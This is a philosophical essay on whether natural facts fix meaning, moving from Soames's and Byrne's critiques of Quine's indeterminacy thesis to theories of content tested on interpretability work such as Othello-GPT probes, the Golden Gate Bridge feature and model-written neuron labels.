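Unlike Evans and Nimtz, Soames accepts that behaviour leaves translation open, but he rejects the first premise. He argues that in other sciences we accept facts that our observations support but don't guarantee. Quine would need an independent reason to treat language differently, and Soames sees none. Byrne replies that Quine's argument from how children learn to speak is such a reason, though Byrne doesn't think it succeeds.

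In the 1999 paper, Soames adds that Quine never makes his behaviourism precise. If it is the view that bodily movements and noises, described without mental vocabulary, determine all the facts about language, it may exclude even stimulus meaning, since assent seems to involve belief. Quine could add facts about stimulus meaning to these physical facts, or rely on stimulus meaning alone, but Soames sees no principled reason to stop there. He thinks the facts that fix reference include historical ones, such as how today's speakers are related to earlier ones and the circumstances in which a word was introduced.

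Quine also can't defend behaviourism by saying that a claim has no content beyond the evidence for it. He thinks evidence underdetermines every significant theory, so this principle would make physics as indeterminate as translation, whereas he wanted indeterminacy to be special to language and mind.

Byrne thinks the problem about assent may have a solution. A behaviourist can replace believing that a sentence is true with being disposed to produce it. A gesture then counts as assent to the sentence if that disposition is among its causes, whatever physical form the gesture takes. Dissent is harder to define. The natural definition, assent to the sentence's negation, isn't available because Quine's linguist uses dissent to find out which native word means "not". Byrne suggests doing without dissent and accepting that the translation of logical words is less settled than Quine thought. This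 repair avoids mental vocabulary, but it is doubtful whether it gives Quine the public data he wanted, because people watching a gesture can't see which disposition caused it.

### The physicalist argument

To answer Chomsky, who saw only ordinary underdetermination here, Quine needed an argument that would also persuade people who weren't behaviourists. Soames finds one in Quine's reply. If we can't deduce from a speaker's behaviour that "gavagai" means the same as "rabbit", it hardly seems to help to learn that certain neurons fire when he says it. The same seems true of any other physical fact. This suggests a second argument:

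1. If the truths of nature determine translation, then the physical truths determine it.
2. The physical truths don't determine translation.
3. So the truths of nature don't determine translation.

The first premise now requires much less to be true, and the second correspondingly more, because the physical truths include everything about brains, history and surroundings as well as behaviour.

Soames objects that "determines" can mean two things. The physical truths *necessitate* a truth about meaning if it is impossible for all of them to hold while that truth fails. They *imply it a priori* if someone who knew them could arrive at it by reasoning alone. Since Saul Kripke's work in the 1970s, many philosophers have separated these two relations, which were often assumed to go together. Soames uses genes as an example. The physical truths may well necessitate that genes are DNA, but he doubts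 that anyone could derive this from physics and the meanings of "gene" and "DNA".

If "determines" means "necessitates", the first premise is plausible, because it would be strange for two situations to be physically identical and yet differ in what people's words mean. But Quine's remark about neurons no longer supports the second premise. To support it, he would have to show that there could be a physical duplicate of our world, with the same brains, rabbits and history, in which "gavagai" meant something else. Our inability to deduce its meaning from a physical description doesn't show that.

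If "determines" instead means "implies a priori", the second premise becomes plausible, because nobody knows how to get from physics to meanings by reasoning alone. But there seems to be no reason to think that a truth of nature must be deducible in this way. Soames considers the sentence "I own a blue car". To deduce it from an ideal physics, he would have to define, in the vocabulary of that physics, what it is to be him, to be a blue car, and to own something. No one has any idea how to do this, but he doesn't conclude that there is no fact about whether he owns a blue car.

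People can know what words mean without being able to deduce those meanings from physical truths. Soames thinks we obviously know what our own words and our neighbours' words mean, and he finds it utterly implausible that we get this knowledge by such a deduction. What speakers assent to is part of our evidence about meaning, but evidence can support a conclusion without implying it a priori.

David Chalmers and Frank Jackson disagree with Soames about how the two readings are related. As Soames describes them, they seem to hold that the physical truths necessitate truths about meaning only if they also imply them a priori. If that is right, a physicalist who admits that meanings can't be deduced from physics must also admit that physics doesn't necessitate them. But the example of the blue car makes the first admission harder to defend. If, contrary to what Soames thinks, an ideal reasoner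 could deduce facts about car ownership from physics, perhaps she could deduce facts about meaning too. If she could deduce neither, then on this view physics doesn't necessitate facts about car ownership either. Quine needs a reason to think that she could deduce the facts about cars but not those about meaning, and the remark about neurons doesn't provide one.

Soames makes a similar charge against Kripke, who asked what fact about a person could make her mean addition by "plus" and not some other function that fits all her past answers. According to *Dispositionalism and Meaning Skepticism* (2001), a response to Soames, Soames thinks both sceptical arguments fail once we use "determines" in a single sense throughout.

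Soames wrote in 2012 that nobody had yet specified a relation of determination that makes both premises plausible, but that this doesn't prove nobody will.

### Bridge principles

Quine wouldn't accept either reading, because he rejected both necessity and the a priori. A definition that he could accept uses only logic and truth: the physical truths determine another truth if they logically entail it when we add true bridge principles. A bridge principle connects the vocabulary of some other subject with the vocabulary of physics. For genes it would have the form

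for every *x*, *x* is a gene if and only if *φ*(*x*),

where *φ* is a formula, possibly a very long one, in the language of physics. It has to be true of all genes and nothing else. It needn't tell us what "gene" means, and the match needn't hold in other possible situations.

But this makes determination too easy to establish. If "gavagai" does mean the same as "rabbit", some physical description should fit exactly the pairs of expressions that have the same meaning, even if it only lists, in physical terms, the expressions people have actually used. The bridge principle that states this match is then true, and together with physics it entails that "gavagai" means the same as "rabbit". Quine could answer that no such principle is true because there are no facts about sameness of meaning for it to match, but that assumes what he set out to prove.

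Quine could require more of a bridge principle, for example that the match hold in every possible situation or be knowable a priori. Either requirement would bring back one of the two notions he rejected, and with it one of the two readings Soames has already considered. In 1975 Michael Friedman used a similar notion of reduction to state Quine's thesis, and concluded that Quine had given no compelling argument for it. Soames calls this conclusion correct but understated.

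### Whether the physicalist argument is Quine's

Byrne agrees that the physicalist argument is bad, but thinks it is too bad to attribute to Quine. If it worked, it would show that there is no fact about who owns a car, what colour the car is, or whether there are any cars, since we can't deduce these facts from fundamental physics either. Quine's thesis was supposed to be about translation, so a reconstruction shouldn't make it a special case of the claim that almost everything is indeterminate. Soames uses the same consideration himself when he says that Quine can't rest his case on a general principle about evidence.

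Byrne also looks at the two papers, from 1969 and 1970, in which Soames finds the physicalist challenge. In the first, Quine complains about people who think that our sentences express particular ideas even when behavioural criteria could never tell us which. In the second, he says that the ultimate justification for a translation of theoretical sentences is substantially just that the observation sentences match up. Both passages suggest that Quine was still relying on behaviour. Still, Quine was a physicalist, so Soames didn't invent the connection. The blue car is a good objection to the physicalist argument, whether or not Quine made that argument, but Byrne argues that refuting it may not answer Quine's actual reasons.

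### The argument from use

Those reasons might be better than the behaviourist argument makes them look. Many philosophers, including Davidson, are attracted to the slogan that meaning is use, which they can accept without any view about how children learn language. Byrne offers a more general argument that leaves "use" open:

1. If the truths of nature determine translation, then the truths about how people use expressions determine it.
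2. The truths about how people use expressions don't determine translation.
3. So the truths of nature don't determine translation.

If "use" covers only what a behaviourist would allow, this is the behaviourist argument again, and Soames will reject the first premise. If "use" also covers facts like the fact that people use "rabbit" to refer to rabbits, the first premise is safe but the second is false. Byrne thinks some account of use between these two might make both premises at least defensible. He cites Vann McGee, who argued in 2005 that there is a plausible case for indeterminacy even if a word's use includes its use in silent thought.

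Counting silent thought as part of use answers the complaint that Quine leaves out a person's mental life. It doesn't answer a rival who permutes reference, because she can reinterpret silent sentences in the same way as spoken ones. It is less clear whether the historical facts that Soames mentions should also count as use. If the way a word was introduced isn't part of its use, Soames has a reason to deny that use alone determines translation. If it is, anyone who says that use leaves translation open has to show that the word's history leaves it open too. So the argument from use may survive Soames's objection to the physicalist argument, but its defenders still have to give a single account of use and support both premises with it.

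### Asserting that nobody asserts anything

Soames also attacks the indeterminacy thesis directly. If there is no fact about whether a native uses "gavagai" to refer to rabbits, rabbit parts or anything else, then no sentence of the form "The native uses 'gavagai' to refer to such-and-such" is true. Soames infers that the native doesn't use the word to refer to anything. The same reasoning applies to every speaker and every word, so nobody would ever use a word to refer to anything.

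Quine never quite says this, but Soames thinks he needs it to escape an absurdity that he raises in "Ontological Relativity". With only rabbits and their parts in view, the reasoning is as follows:

1. There is no fact about whether anyone's word, even one's own word "rabbit", refers to all and only rabbits or to all and only undetached rabbit parts.
2. If so, a word refers to all and only rabbits only if it equally refers to all and only undetached rabbit parts.
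3. If that is how words work, then there is no difference between rabbits and undetached rabbit parts.
4. So there is no difference between rabbits and undetached rabbit parts.

The conclusion is false, and the first step is Quine's own doctrine. On Soames's reading, Quine also accepts the second step, so he has to reject the third. He can do that only if no word refers to all and only rabbits. In that case, it is trivially true that any word referring to all and only rabbits also refers to rabbit parts, just as it is that every unicorn in Paris is white, and nothing follows about rabbits.

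Quine accepted that "rabbit" refers to rabbits. Soames thinks that Quine here replaced the ordinary notion of reference with one that could be defined by a list. A predicate *P* of Quine's present language refers to an object *o* if and only if *P* is "rabbit" and *o* is a rabbit, or *P* is "dog" and *o* is a dog, and so on through all his predicates. For other people's words, Quine first translates them into his own. That isn't what we ordinarily mean by "refers". If someone says that Maria's word refers to rabbits, what he says could have been true even if he had never existed, and John could believe it without having any beliefs about the person who said it or that person's language.

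Quine can't keep belief and assertion in the ordinary sense either. If there were a fact about which things a speaker believes to be rabbits, we could find the term he is disposed to apply to just those things and translate it as "rabbit". Quine accepts this consequence in *Word and Object*, where he leaves belief and similar attitudes out of the scheme that describes the "true and ultimate structure of reality".

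Quine's view implies that, strictly speaking, nobody ever asserts anything. But if Quine asserts this, he has asserted something, so what he asserts is false. The same goes for believing it and arguing for it. Soames concludes that the view undermines itself.

A Quinean might reply that he doesn't assert his view in the ordinary sense, but only produces sentences that are true in his replacement sense. Soames answers that the indeterminacy thesis is about all truths, while the replacement notion of truth applies only to sentences of one's own present language. Three hundred years ago, the true physical sentences people could formulate may not have determined the true biological ones, but nothing interesting followed from this, because the physical vocabulary was too limited. If the thesis is only about the sentences Quine can now formulate, it may be just as uninteresting.

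To avoid this problem, David Lewis suggested to Soames that an arrangement of elementary particles, rather than a set of sentences, could determine a claim. Soames replied that it is hard to say what it means for an arrangement to determine a claim without using ordinary truth again, as we would if we said that the claim is true in every possible world with that arrangement.

### Declining to say either

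Byrne thinks the charge needs a correction. Quine says there is no fact of the matter about what "rabbit" refers to. If it were true that "rabbit" doesn't refer to rabbits, there would be a fact of the matter. Also, if the physical truths don't determine that the word refers to rabbits, it would be natural to say that they don't determine that it doesn't. So Quine can decline to accept either "'Rabbit' refers to rabbits" or its negation.

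Soames had developed a model for this in his work on vagueness. The rules for a vague word may settle that it applies to some things and not to others, and leave the rest undecided. A careful speaker neither applies the word to those undecided cases nor denies that it applies. Byrne suggests treating "refers" as an extreme case, in which the rules and the facts never settle that it applies to anything.

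In 1999, Soames considered a version of this position on which a Quinean says that "gavagai" refers to something, but rejects every claim about what it refers to. If "gavagai" refers to rabbits or to rabbit parts, however, those alternatives can't both be untrue. The Quinean therefore has to refuse to accept either alternative without calling them untrue. Soames thinks that some claims do have this status, but he doesn't see how a claim could acquire it merely because physics doesn't determine whether it is true. Quine also did not like gaps between truth and falsity.

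The correction also leaves Quine with a version of the original problem. On Byrne's reading, he must decline to accept the sentence "Sometimes someone asserts something." But if he succeeds in asserting that we should decline to accept it, the sentence is true. His theory then tells us not to accept a truth, though it doesn't imply a falsehood about assertion.

Davidson is in a better position, because he gives up facts about reference but keeps facts about belief and truth conditions. He can say that people, including himself, assert things, so Soames's charge doesn't apply to him directly.

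### What a speaker knows about her own words

In 1987, John Searle tried to refute Quine from the first-person point of view. A speaker who says "rabbit" knows that she means rabbit and not rabbit part. Her behaviour fits both meanings, so if all the facts about meaning were facts about behaviour, there would be no difference for her to know. Searle concluded that behaviourism about meaning is false.

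George replies on Quine's behalf that this knowledge has nothing to do with looking inward. For Quine, private intentions are irrelevant to what words refer to, even if speakers have them. The speaker is only taking her own language at face value. Quine might add that this does not help us choose between interpretations of her words. If we reinterpret "rabbit" to refer to rabbit parts and adjust her other words to match, she will still say "I mean rabbit, not rabbit part" just as confidently.

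Davidson could say that the speaker knows what it takes for "That's a rabbit" to be true, and that this differs from what it takes for "That's a rabbit part" to be true. A permutation of reference preserves both sets of truth conditions, so it preserves the difference she knows about. Searle can reply to both philosophers that he is relying on her awareness of what she is thinking, not on which sentences she accepts. Thinking about a rabbit is different from thinking about one of its parts, and she can tell which she is doing. That is hard to deny, but to use it against Davidson, Searle must show that she is aware of what each part of a thought stands for, as well as the truth conditions of the whole thought.

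If Searle is right, the indeterminacy thesis is false. Soames's point about "determines" is easier to defend because it claims less. It removes one argument for indeterminacy, but the thesis could still be true. Bostrom, in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, thought that nobody had given a good argument on either side. Soames has shown that we have no evident reason to deny that the physical truths necessitate what "gavagai" means, but not that they do necessitate it. Even philosophers who believed that they do could disagree about whether the speaker's brain, the rabbits around him or the history of the word makes "gavagai" a word for rabbits.

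## Causes, function and use as what fixes a feature's content

Philosophers who think that natural facts settle content have looked for those facts in what causes a state, what the state is for and how the rest of the system uses it. None of these requires an interpreter. They developed their theories for people and animals, but trained networks are good for testing them because researchers can record and change any activation.

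### Information and error

Smoke carries information about fire because, under normal conditions, there is smoke only where there is fire. Fred Dretske built a theory of content on this relation in 1981. He defined a signal as carrying the information that something is *F* if the probability that it is *F* is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but lower given only what the receiver already knows. A thermometer can carry information about a room's temperature even if nobody enters the room.

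Information in this sense can't be false. If something other than a fire could have produced the smoke, the smoke didn't carry the information that there was a fire. So if representing something were just carrying information about it, misrepresentation would be impossible, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out.

Landau and Keren illustrate the difficulty with an example from Jerry Fodor. Suppose a state in someone's brain occurs when she sees a dog, and also when she sees a horse in poor light. We want to say that she has mistaken the horse for a dog. But the state correlates better with dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light than with dogs, and if its content is dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light, she made no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

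Dretske answered that content is fixed during learning. A teacher corrects a child until the child's state occurs only with dogs, and later occurrences with horses then count as errors. Fodor replied that a horse seen in poor light during the lessons would also have caused the state. He proposed that horses cause the state only because dogs do, whereas dogs would still cause it if horses didn't. This correctly treats the horse case as an error, but it relies on facts about which causal connections depend on which others, and those facts need explaining.

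### Fly, food or small dark moving thing

A frog snaps at flies, but it will also snap at a pellet that an experimenter throws past it. Jerome Lettvin and colleagues reported in 1959 that some cells in the frog's eye respond strongly to small, dark moving objects, and that a frog will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move. The state that triggers the snap might represent a fly, food, or a small, dark moving thing. The frog's behavior is the same in each case, but whether snapping at the pellet is a mistake depends on which content we choose.

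| What moves past the frog | "Fly" | "Food" | "Small dark moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An edible fly | correct | correct | correct |
| An edible beetle | mistaken | correct | correct |
| A poisonous fly | correct | mistaken | correct |
| A pellet | mistaken | mistaken | correct |

Ruth Millikan's answer relies on proper functions. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but only the pumping explains why animals with hearts survived, so pumping is what the heart is for. Millikan applies this to the parts of the frog that use the signal, its tongue and stomach. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when they caught food, so on her view the signal represents food.

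Karen Neander starts from the part of the frog that produces the signal. An eye that responds to a pellet is working as a frog's eye should, and a biologist explaining how the frog sees would mention size, darkness and motion, not nutrition. So on her view the signal represents a small dark moving thing. The frog can still be wrong, for example if a damaged eye sends the signal when nothing is there.

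Fodor objected that evolutionary history can't settle which of these contents is the right one. In the ponds where frogs evolved, nearly every small dark moving thing was food, so a frog that hunted one also caught the other. A distinction from the philosopher Elliott Sober partly answers this objection. Suppose a sieve lets only the smallest balls through, and all the smallest balls are green. The balls that get through are green, but they get through because they are small. In the same way, evolution favoured catching these insects because they were nutritious, whatever else they had in common. But their size and motion also mattered, because they made the frog's cells fire, and this firing helped the frog because the insects were nutritious. The history therefore rules out many candidates but leaves at least two. To choose between them, we have to decide whether how the signal is produced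 matters more than how it is used.

Lewis's reference magnetism offers a way to choose between candidate contents that doesn't depend on history. It holds that some properties are more eligible to be meant than others. Being a dog is a more natural property than being either a dog or a horse in poor light, so it is the better candidate when both fit equally well. For the frog, eligibility seems to favour Neander's answer, because we can define a small dark moving thing in roughly physical terms, whereas defining frog food would require a long account of frog digestion. But there is often a related property that is simpler than the one we want. Having a certain outline is probably easier to define physically than being a dog, yet we don't conclude that "dog" means an outline. So eligibility is better at eliminating strange candidates than at choosing among reasonable ones.

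### What training can supply

Language models didn't evolve, which matters if content depends on evolutionary history. Landau and Keren discuss Davidson's example of Swampman, an exact physical duplicate of a man, created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman behaves just like the man but has no evolutionary history, so on this view nothing in his head is about anything. The philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts that Swampman would have no settled contents at first, but thinks he would acquire them as he learned from success and failure.

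Training gives a network a history of this kind. Researchers measure how bad its outputs are with a number called the loss, *L*, and repeatedly change each weight *w* by a small step that should reduce it:

*w* ← *w* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*w*,

where *η* sets the size of the step. After enough steps, many internal patterns exist because they helped to lower the loss. This gives a standard of success and failure that doesn't depend on anyone's later interpretation of the network, although people chose the loss.

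But the frog's problem arises here too. Suppose an image classifier has a unit that responds to a certain fur texture, and later layers use it to produce the label "cat". If nearly all the furry things in the training images were cats, the unit lowered the loss both by responding to fur and by indicating cats. Neander's approach suggests that the unit represents fur, and Millikan's that it represents cats.

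A language model's task is also less clear than a frog's. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, notes that current models are trained in several stages with different objectives, and that it is uncertain whether what they pick up from a prompt counts as learning in the relevant sense. In the first and longest stage, the task is to predict text. A state that helps with this might represent a bridge, or only the kind of text in which people discuss it. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière suggest that later training gives models tasks that involve the world, such as giving true answers.

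Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, objects that theories like Dretske's can't explain how a system first comes to represent anything, because learning to use an indicator already requires a system organised to use it. That may be right, but Wu separates this from the question of what determines a state's content once it has content, and a theory could answer that question without explaining how representation begins.

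### Harding's three criteria

Harding turns these ideas into tests. She proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. In one of her examples, the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. Explaining the error by saying that BERT mistook "waltzes" for a verb makes sense only if something in BERT represents parts of speech and can misrepresent them.

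Probes test for information. Write *H*(*Z*) for how uncertain we are about a property *Z* before looking at the activations *h*, and *H*(*Z* | *h*) for how uncertain we remain afterwards. The information that *h* carries about *Z* is

*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*).

A probe that does well on inputs it hasn't seen before shows that this quantity is at least a certain size.

To test for use, researchers have to remove the information, change nothing else and see whether the output gets worse. The first requirement is hard to meet because nobody knows how the later layers extract the information. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for those layers, and asks that the change make every plausible probe less certain. The second is hard because one activation vector carries information about many properties. To fill the gap in "The man with the children … at us", BERT needs the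 information that "man" is singular, but the same vector may also carry the information that "children" is plural. As Williams and colleagues report, Harding argues that one popular method of erasing information can't separate the content a researcher is targeting from other content that happens to accompany it.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the criterion of misrepresentation as unnecessary, and also objects that tying representation to a particular task makes the resulting claims less general. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats the criterion as redundant for identifying beliefs. Without it, we may still be able to tell *that* a state represents something, but it is hard to see how we could tell *what* the state represents, because with no standard of error we can always add the apparent mistakes to the content, as with the dog and the horse.

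### Black and white, or mine and yours

A network that plays the board game Othello provides a real case of rival contents. Two players, one with black discs and one with white, take turns placing them on an 8 × 8 board. A player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of her own flips them to her colour, and every move must flip at least one disc. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million random legal games, each written as a list of the squares played. The model received no board, colours or rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When they left out of the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, the figure was still 0.02%, so the network hadn't simply memorised games.

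Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, misclassified at least 20% of squares. Nonlinear probes misclassified only 1.7% at the best layer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a nonlinear probe might be computing the board rather than reading it from the activations. But the same kind of probe misclassified more than 25% of squares on an untrained network, so training had at least made the board much easier to recover.

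Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with 75.0% with "black" and "white".

The descriptions "black or white" and "mine or yours" carry the same information once we know whose turn it is, because "mine" means black when black is to move and white when white is. So if the activations also register the turn, they leave as much uncertainty about black and white as about mine and yours, and we can't use Harding's criterion of information to choose between the two descriptions.

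We can define each pair of labels in terms of the other and the turn, so neither is simpler on paper. But the network isn't neutral. Suppose it stores *m*, which is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", along one direction, and *t*, which is 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, along another. A disc is black when *m* and *t* are equal. A linear probe for black has to find numbers *a*, *b* and *k* that make

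*am* + *bt* + *k*

positive when *m* and *t* are equal and negative when they differ. Adding the two cases where they are equal gives 2*k*, so *k* must be positive. Adding the two cases where they differ also gives 2*k*, so *k* must be negative. No such probe exists. If the network had stored black and white instead, linear probes for "mine" would have failed for the same reason.

The 75% fits this explanation. About 53% of squares are empty on average, so a probe that identified all the empty squares and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 76.5% of the time.

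It matters that a probe is linear because the network's later layers also begin by taking weighted sums, so they can extract "mine" in one step, whereas extracting "black" would take further computation. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) adds that the rules for legal moves depend only on which discs are yours and which are your opponent's. Nanda and colleagues also found parts of the network that take information only from the current player's earlier moves, and others that take it only from the opponent's. So both the causes of the state and its use support "mine" as its content.

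Interventions also support this, though less directly. Nanda and colleagues edited the board by adding the direction for "mine" to the network's activations, then compared its predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The network averaged 2.72 errors per position without the edit and 0.10 with it. The earlier method, which uses a nonlinear probe for black and white and computes a separate change for each case, averaged 0.12, so a successful edit doesn't by itself show that the researcher has the right label. The stronger evidence for "mine" is that the same direction works whichever player is to move. Adding it makes a square count as black on black's turn and as white on white's turn, which a direction for "black" shouldn't do.

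Someone could still say that the network represents black through "mine" and the turn together. Researchers could test this by changing the signal for the turn but not the signals for the squares. The predicted moves should stay the same if later layers rely on "mine" and "yours", but switch to the other player's moves if those layers rely on the colours.

Nanda and colleagues are cautious about what counts as a natural feature. They imagine a neuron in a model of physics whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. Since gravity depends on the squared distance, we could call the activation a simple code for the squared distance or a more complicated code for the distance. The choice matters little here, because any activation that is accurate for one is accurate for the other. "Mine" and "black" differ more, because a black disc that nobody flips for three turns stays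 black but changes from "mine" to "yours" and back.

### Empty or not yet played

The network's code for empty squares is closer to the frog example. In ordinary Othello, a square never becomes empty again once someone has played on it. So apart from the four central squares, which start out filled, a square is empty exactly when it hasn't appeared in the list of moves. Nanda and colleagues found that the direction for "empty" is almost opposite to the direction the first layer uses to pass on which squares have been played. They conclude that it encodes "not played". But the later layers need to find legal moves, and whether a move is legal depends on whether the square is empty.

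Neander's approach therefore seems to favour "not yet played", and Millikan's seems to favour "empty". Intervention doesn't settle which label is right. When Nanda and colleagues pushed a used square in this direction, errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02 per position, but we would expect the network to treat the square as available under either label. No legal game could distinguish the two labels either.

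A different game can separate empty squares from squares no one has played on. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on several variants, including one in which players remove trapped discs instead of flipping them, so a square can be empty although someone has played on it. Linear probes could still read "mine", "yours" and "empty" accurately, so a network trained on that variant must track more than which squares players have used. This doesn't tell us what the direction in the original network represents, because that network never had to separate the two, much as frogs in ponds without pellets never had to distinguish food from small dark moving things.

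### Later work on Othello

Later studies support the original finding. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models and reported up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board with a method that needs no labelled examples. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating the board and then using it to find legal moves, an account that many follow-up studies also support.

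This account must be incomplete, because Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer than the correct board. Editing the board still changed the predictions late in the game, so the network probably has more than one way of finding moves. The board is also shared between layers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares it to scratch paper that several layers write on and read from, which would explain why editing several layers works better than editing one.

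Chawla and colleagues also trained networks on two games at once. A probe trained on one game's boards could edit the other game's boards nearly as well as that game's own probe. In the game where players remove discs, this worked even though the two probes' directions were only moderately similar, at about 0.67 on a scale where 1 means identical. So a successful edit doesn't show which game's board a direction is about. The direction may be about neither in particular, if the network uses one code for whichever game it is playing.

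### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The Golden Gate Bridge feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet is a harder case, because nobody can list everything the model might represent. Some rival labels are easy to rule out. The feature doesn't just detect the English words, since it responds to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, even though the researchers trained their sparse autoencoder only on text.

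They also set the feature to ten times its normal maximum. When someone asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that later layers connect the feature with the bridge, but it should carry limited weight in a theory based on function, because the feature never reached that strength in training and the effect doesn't show what the feature normally does. Removing the feature, or changing it within its usual range, would be better evidence. The experiment also doesn't distinguish between the contents "the Golden Gate Bridge" and "this text is about the Golden Gate Bridge", since a feature with either content should make the model write about the bridge.

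The weaker response to other bridges raises the disjunction problem again. It may be a small error, like taking a horse for a dog, or the feature may represent bridges more generally, and the Golden Gate Bridge most strongly. Researchers could try to decide by looking at use, removing the weak activation while the model reads about the Brooklyn Bridge. If the model's predictions got worse, the later layers were using the activation as information about that bridge, and it would be odd to call the activation an error. If the predictions improved or stayed the same, the narrower label, "Golden Gate Bridge", would look better. A label based only on the texts that activate the feature most strongly would miss this difference.

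### Labels written by models

A sparse autoencoder can produce millions of features, too many for people to label by hand, so researchers often use a language model instead. They give the model passages that strongly activate a feature and prompt it for a short description. Then they give a model only the description, have it predict how active the feature will be on other passages, and compare the predictions with the real activations.

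Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this method in 2023, in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. They used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of one type in GPT-2 XL. Only a little over 1,000 labels scored 0.8 or more, where 1 would be a perfect match. One reason is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

Even a high score mainly shows that a label fits what activates a neuron. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested this project's highest-scoring labels. They checked whether each neuron was active on all and only the text its label described, and whether changing the neuron affected how the model handled the labelled concept. They found many errors on the first test and little or no causal effect on the second.

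More recent studies find a similar mismatch in other kinds of feature. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, found that labels based on what activates a feature often failed to describe what it does to the output. Labels described these effects better when they were based on the words the feature makes more likely, and combining both kinds of evidence worked best overall. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored features separately on how well they capture patterns in the input and on whether they have an understandable effect on the output. Few features scored high on both. Using only features with a clear effect on the output made steering two to three times more effective.

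If a feature's causes and effects suggest the same label, as they largely do for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, it makes little difference whether we follow Neander's theory of content or Millikan's. For many features the labels apparently differ, so the choice matters. Some of the mismatch may arise because a feature can have a definite effect that people find hard to describe. A feature might track a count that only the next layer uses, and no description of the text would capture that.

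Researchers have also trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues report that such a model could recover facts another model learned in extra training, even when those facts weren't in that model's input text. But *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that a model could pass some earlier tests of this approach without access to the activations, and that the descriptions often reflected information already in the describing model. Such a model is in effect a probe that answers in sentences, so its answers can't show whether the other model uses the information.

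### Which labels an intervention can separate

An intervention can favour one label over another only if the labels predict different results in some case that researchers can set up. This condition divides the examples as follows.

| Rival labels | Where they differ | Can experiments on the network separate them? |
|---|---|---|
| "Mine" and "black" | When the turn changes | Yes |
| "Golden Gate Bridge" and "the words 'Golden Gate Bridge'" | Photographs and other languages | Yes |
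| "Golden Gate Bridge" and "bridge" | Text about other bridges | Probably, by removing weak activations |
| "Empty" and "not yet played" | Only in games with different rules | No, if it knows only ordinary Othello |
| "This disc is mine" and "the moves so far make this disc mine" | Never | No |
| "Golden Gate Bridge" and whatever a permutation puts in its place | Never, if we reinterpret everything else to match | No |

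If contents are structured propositions, "this disc is mine" and "the moves so far make this disc mine" are different contents, because only the second is about moves. If contents are sets of possible worlds, and the rules of Othello hold in all the worlds we are considering, they are the same content.

A causal theorist can still reject the permuted label for the bridge, but only by appealing to facts outside the network. People photographed and wrote about the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model learned from those photographs and texts. The Othello network has no such connection to discs. A program generated its 20 million games by choosing legal moves at random, and nobody placed a disc on a board. A causal theorist can therefore more easily claim that the feature in Claude is about a bridge than that the Othello network's states are about discs, even though researchers understand the Othello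 network much better.

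## Whether relational structure alone can fix content

One way to reject a permuted label is to appeal to causes and history outside the network, but some philosophers hope to do it with relational structure alone. If a map's dots have no names, there may still be only one way to match them to towns that keeps the distances between dots proportional to the distances between towns. That seems to settle which town each dot stands for. Perhaps the states of a brain or a network get their contents in the same way, from how they are related to one another and how this pattern fits the world.

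### Matching one structure to another

A structure, in the sense needed here, is a set of things together with some relations among them. An isomorphism is a one-to-one pairing between two structures that preserves the relations and leaves nothing without a partner. If *R* is a relation on the first set and *S* is the corresponding relation on the second, the pairing *f* has to satisfy

*R*(*x*, *y*) if and only if *S*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*))

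for all *x* and *y* in the first set. An automorphism is an isomorphism between a structure and itself. Pairing each thing with itself always counts, so every structure has at least one.

A triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 can be matched to a copy of itself in only one way, because each corner joins a different pair of side lengths. An equilateral triangle can be matched to its copy in six ways, because its corners can be paired with the copy's corners in any order. The number of matchings always equals the number of the structure's automorphisms, which are the mappings of the structure onto itself that preserve all its relations. If *f* and *g* are two different matchings, going to the copy by *f* and returning by *g* is an automorphism that moves at least one element.

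The number of matchings depends on which relations they must preserve. If we ignore lengths and require only that corners joined by a side stay joined, the 3-4-5 triangle also has six.

Othello's board has a few symmetries of this kind. Rotating it 180 degrees, or reflecting it across either diagonal, leaves the opening position unchanged and turns every legal game into another legal game. The 20 million random games in Li and colleagues' experiment are therefore compatible with four ways of matching the network's input symbols to squares. The researchers know which matching is right because they wrote down the games.

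### Newman's objection

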